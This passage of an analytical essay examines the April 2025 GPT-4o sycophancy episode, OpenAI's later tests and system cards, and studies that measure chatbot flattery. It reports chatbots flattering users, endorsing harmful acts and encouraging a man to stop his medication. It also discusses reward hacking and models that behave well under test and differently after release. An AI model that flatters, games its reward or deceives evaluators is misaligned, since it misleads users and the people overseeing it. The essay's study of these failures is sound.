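John Pressman, a writer on AI, objected that outsiders knew too little to judge. OpenAI might have been careless, or it might have taken every reasonable precaution, which would be bad news because it would mean that such failures are hard to avoid. In his view, the May post lacked the detail to tell a deployment blunder from "a five alarm fire". Mowshowitz agreed that outsiders knew little about how the sycophancy had got into the model, but thought they knew enough about the launch. OpenAI had failed to test for an obvious fault and then overruled the experts who sensed trouble, which he considered close to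 a five-alarm fire. He still found this encouraging, because a company can correct careless mistakes.

His distinction holds up well. The launch decision is the best-documented part of the episode, and later newspaper reporting makes it look worse. Pressman is still right about the training, since nobody outside OpenAI has seen the reward weights or a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal.

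### What OpenAI has done since

Within about three months, OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports less sycophancy than in GPT-4o, both on fixed prompts and in real traffic. The company had also begun to score answers for sycophancy and use the score as a reward signal in training. In the example above, suppose thumbs ratings carry half the weight and the flattering reply scores higher. If OpenAI now gives a fifth of the total weight to a signal that scores the frank reply 0.9 and the flattering one 0.2, the frank reply scores 0.72 overall and the flattering one 0.62. OpenAI can then keep using thumbs ratings, provided that the new scorer detects flattery.

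That offsets the effects of training on users' preferences, but Mowshowitz had asked OpenAI to give up such training. GPT-5 also came with a router, a program that decides which of several models should answer a message, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include which responses people prefer. The router doesn't write the answers, so it can't learn to flatter users directly, but OpenAI was clearly still training on their preferences.

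OpenAI has published its sycophancy results less regularly. The safety chapter of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has headings for disallowed content, vision and mental health, but none for sycophancy, though OpenAI may well still run the tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a new set of tests for emotional reliance, a subject the company's May post had described as confined to research, alongside work with more than 170 mental health experts.

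Testing every rule in the Model Spec took longer. Outside researchers did so before OpenAI had a full set of tests of its own. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated audit of 16 models from six developers, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored an average of 79 per cent. Guo and Wolfe published OpenAI's own suite in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (March 2026). Its 596 prompts cover every section of the Spec that applies to text. Another OpenAI model grades each answer from 1 to 7, and an answer passes if the median of five grades is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent.

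This goes a long way towards what Adler and Mowshowitz wanted, but its coverage is thin. The suite has fewer than three prompts for each of its 225 focus areas, and they are simple, everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view" and caution that the scores do not reflect how important each rule is. They present the suite as a complement to the tests that inform release decisions, and do not say that a poor score would stop a launch. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, argues that developers should report a result for every behaviour in their specs or explain why they have none. He still found cases where it was unclear whether a rule had a matching test.

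OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to communicate better. The *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gives an update to the everyday chat model its own name and describes the intended change in manner, including fewer needless caveats. In April 2025, OpenAI told users only of "subtle changes". Users can also now choose among several personalities, as OpenAI promised in its first post.

The promise to block launches over bad behaviour is harder to check, because a company has little reason to announce a model it decided not to release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff may use such a model internally. The overview lists this process among protections against harmful cyber actions, so it doesn't show that a vibe checker's worry about flattery would now stop a chatbot update. OpenAI promised alpha testing only "in some cases",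 so that promise is almost impossible to break.

OpenAI's incentives also may not have changed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told them that people returning shows ChatGPT is useful, and often it does. But someone who comes back every day for praise counts the same as someone who comes back for good advice, so the number of daily users cannot measure the long-term satisfaction that OpenAI promised to weigh.

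Some of the missing evidence may still come out. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

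## The episode as an example of alignment failure

Since May 2025, writers have used the April update as an example of several different things. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* used it to show that aligning AI with human values is a subtle goal, because training meant to achieve it had produced a chatbot bent on affirming its users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which four former US government technologists wrote that July for policymakers and regulators, calls it reward hacking. Esben Kran, founder of the AI safety research firm Apart Research, described it to VentureBeat as an early warning of chatbots that manipulate people for commercial ends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite a news report about it in the journal *Science* as an example of flattery that may look mostly harmless, then present evidence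 that flattery does harm.

### Reward hacking, a bad reward and deception

In reward hacking, a model gets a high score in training in a way its developers did not intend, without improving the quality the score is supposed to measure. For example, a coding model trained to write programs that pass a set of tests could get a full score with a program that doesn't work and only prints the answers those tests expect.

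A badly chosen reward is a different fault. The score measures what it is meant to measure, but the developers have rewarded the wrong thing or given it too much weight. Deliberate deception would be more serious than either. A deceptive model misleads people to get something, and one sign of deception would be good behaviour during tests followed by different behaviour after release.

Georgetown Law argues that GPT-4o learned to please the customer immediately instead of helping, and so exploited the feedback it was trained on. Many people use "reward hacking" broadly enough to cover this. In a narrower sense, the term applies only if the model was rewarded for answers that users didn't really like. Lambert suspected that OpenAI had trained a program to predict thumbs-up ratings and that GPT-4o had learned to fool it. If that fully explained the behaviour, real users should have been less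 impressed than the program predicted. But in the A/B test they liked the new version. Training on thumbs ratings seems to have produced the approval that the ratings measure, so a badly chosen or overweighted reward fits the evidence better. Georgetown Law quotes a Reddit comment in which Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, made a similar point, saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

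Engineers can build a more accurate predictor of human approval if the existing one overestimates how much people approve of flattery. But if people do approve of flattery, a more accurate predictor will only train the model to flatter them better.

Nothing OpenAI or anyone else has published suggests deception. The word "sycophant" can mislead here because it also has a more ominous meaning in alignment research. Cotra's 2021 essay compared the developers of advanced AI to an eight-year-old who has inherited a company and must hire an adult to run it. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* summarises the analogy by dividing the applicants into saints, who genuinely want to help, sycophants, who want to make the child happy in the short run even at the child's long-term expense, and schemers, who want the money and power for themselves. All of them have reason to behave well at the interview,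 so the child can't easily tell them apart.

The April model behaved like a sycophant, but Cotra's categories describe a system's goals, and she worried about systems capable enough to hide theirs. GPT-4o openly praised users, both in the A/B test and after release, and some of OpenAI's testers noticed before launch that it felt wrong. Its answers don't show that it had a goal of pleasing people, because training could equally have given it a habit of praise, as it gives models a habit of using bullet points.

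### Whether the label fits

An alignment failure occurs when training produces a model that pursues something other than what its developers intended. The update fits this definition because the flattery came from training and broke the Model Spec, and OpenAI said afterwards that the model had behaved "in ways that were not intended". It is a better example than most because the model passed the company's tests and reached a product with 500 million weekly users, whereas much of the earlier evidence came from experiments that researchers had designed to bring such behaviour out.

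OpenAI withdrew the model once it saw the result, which it would hardly have done if it had intended that result. A sceptic could reply that perhaps the model did exactly what the company asked, since OpenAI wanted people to like ChatGPT, chose to reward the answers they liked and launched the version they preferred. But the gap between what developers want and what they reward is one of the main things that alignment researchers study.

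The main rival view is that OpenAI simply managed a product badly. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy*, a newsletter item from the week of the rollback, called the release "extremely irresponsible" given how many people use ChatGPT, and concluded that OpenAI was not testing its products nearly enough. Willison called the fault a "personality bug". Georgetown Law's brief discusses reward hacking, but it also contains plenty of material that supports this view. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems, and nearly half of its researchers working on the safety of such systems reportedly left in the following months. Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing.

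A better-staffed safety team might not have stopped the update, since OpenAI overruled the testers who did have doubts. The episode can also be both a management failure and an alignment failure. If a drug company overrules its doctors and sells a pill with a harmful side effect, the sale is a management failure, but the pill's chemistry still causes the side effect. Similarly, the flattering model reached the public because OpenAI decided to launch it, but it flattered users because of how it was trained.

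A more damaging objection is that the example is too easy. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a general essay on AI safety, argues that if developers only had to train away faults they could easily detect, alignment would be at the trivial end of the scale of difficulty. The April flattery was such a fault. Users spotted it within hours, and OpenAI removed the model within days. The episode alone is therefore weak evidence that alignment is hard.

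Mowshowitz argues that people caught this model only because its flattery was crude. Kran has a similar worry but is more suspicious of OpenAI. He told VentureBeat he feared that the company, after this embarrassment, would make sure sycophancy was "more competently developed" so that the public wouldn't notice it next time. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. Mowshowitz's scenario doesn't require anyone to plan it, because ratings will favour subtle flattery as long as users like it and don't recognise it, two conditions that researchers can test.

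Kran and his colleagues built DarkBench, a set of prompts that checks chatbots for six kinds of manipulation, including sycophancy, and ran it on models from five companies. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of sycophancy. VentureBeat concluded that a model's behaviour can change dramatically between minor updates. That is plausible if the researchers tested an earlier version of GPT-4o, but DarkBench's prompts may also fail to draw out the kind of praise people complained about.

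### What later studies measured

Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, studied chatbot advice about personal life, where there is often no correct answer to check the advice against. They gave three sets of prompts to 11 models from seven developers and counted how often each model explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Number | Models' average rate of endorsement |
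|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% above people, who endorsed the asker 39% of the time |
| Posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts, such as lying or forgery | 6,560 | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues chart the first figure as a difference from the human rate, so it is probably in percentage points, which would mean that models endorsed the asker about 87 per cent of the time. The Reddit test allowed only two verdicts and used only posts whose writers were in the wrong. A model that chose at random would have scored 50 per cent without flattering anyone, so this result alone is not enough to distinguish sycophancy from poor judgement.

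The figure for harmful acts excludes replies that took no clear position. For a typical model, only 1,432 replies counted, about a fifth of the total, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one harmful statement in ten. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) does not mention this exclusion and reports that models endorsed the harmful behaviour 47 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues did find that models were more affirming than people regardless of how they treated the unclear replies.

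According to a preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), these tests used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. This was not the version that OpenAI withdrew, so the results describe the ordinary level of flattery in chatbots that had not been recalled.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then examined how flattery affects the people who receive it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

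People whose chatbot took their side came away more certain that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where people had less at stake. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the flattering one.

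Participants also preferred the flattering model. In the live chats they rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. This supports Mowshowitz's claim that immediate approval rewards flattery even when flattery serves people badly. The support is weaker than it seems, because the other chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore compared flattery with condemnation, and didn't offer people a fair hearing followed by a frank opinion. It also ended after one conversation, so it can't show whether people tire of praise.

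The results are more troubling on whether people notice flattery, since participants rated the flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective. According to Stanford, one reason may be that the models used neutral, academic-sounding language and seldom told users outright that they were right. One user asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. This reply is much closer to the subtle flattery Mowshowitz predicted than to anything in the April screenshots, although models that predate his post already flattered users this way.

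Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates how often such answers occur in ordinary use of one chatbot, which experiments can't show. The company took a random sample of a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In roughly 38,000 of them, people wanted advice about their own lives. An automatic grader, itself a version of Claude, then checked these for excessive praise and for giving way under pressure.

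It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12 per cent of the requests for guidance, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. The spirituality figure is striking after ChatGPT's replies to self-declared prophets in April, though it is hard to say how much a chatbot should argue with someone's faith, and another grader might have judged these conversations differently. Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back, at 18 per cent against 9.

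Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training its next models. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, taken from those users had shared through the feedback buttons. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic cautions that it changed many things between the two models and can't say how much the new training contributed. Its 9 per cent rate isn't comparable with the rates in *Science* because Anthropic counted whole conversations and used a different definition.

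OpenAI also reported progress in its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of prompts, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones. The comparison was with the GPT-4o then in use, not the version withdrawn in April. If these tests miss the same subtle kinds of flattery as the sycophancy score that OpenAI used as a reward in training, the model could improve on both and still flatter people in those ways.

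Obvious sycophancy therefore looks fairly easy to reduce once a company measures it and trains against it. This supports the view that the April update was a fixable product fault. But Mowshowitz's forecast requires that people not see a flattering chatbot as less objective, and the participants in the Stanford experiments didn't.

### What the retirement of GPT-4o adds

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, over further protests, and said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day.

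The protests show that some people were strongly attached to a model with a reputation for flattery. They are poor evidence of how many people felt this way, and the 0.1 per cent figure isn't much better, because free users could no longer choose GPT-4o. People may also have missed its warmth, writing style or familiarity. The protesters were defending a different version from the April one, which OpenAI never brought back.

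### Claims of psychological harm

Georgetown Law's brief links sycophancy to several people in crisis, whose stories came from a New York Times investigation. ChatGPT told one man, who feared he was living in a false reality, to stop taking his anti-anxiety medication and take more ketamine. Another man, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, formed a romantic attachment to the chatbot and died after charging at police officers with a knife. The brief presents these cases as examples of the effects of sycophancy in general and does not attribute them to the April version.

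The distinction is easy to miss because most of these stories became public after the update had made sycophancy famous. Mowshowitz wrote in May 2025 that reports of ChatGPT reinforcing delusions had been around for a while. He thought the update had made things much worse, but said he would love to know how often it happened. The only evidence of a sudden change that he quoted came from Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur, who said he had received at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" as usual in his inbox after the update. Leahy called this purely anecdotal, and inventing such a theory does not mean that a person is ill.

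The April update could not have contributed to the death at issue in the best-known lawsuit. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that GPT-4o contributed to his suicide. He died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, and their complaint concerns the behavior of earlier versions. The update was also in use for no more than about five days, so it can explain only a small part of the harm that people have reported over many months.

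The update may still have hurt some users. Georgetown Law asked whether and how OpenAI had told people that the answers they received while the update was live raised safety concerns. Only OpenAI could measure the damage. It could compare how often conversations turned to delusions or stopping medication in the two groups of its A/B test, but it has published no such comparison.
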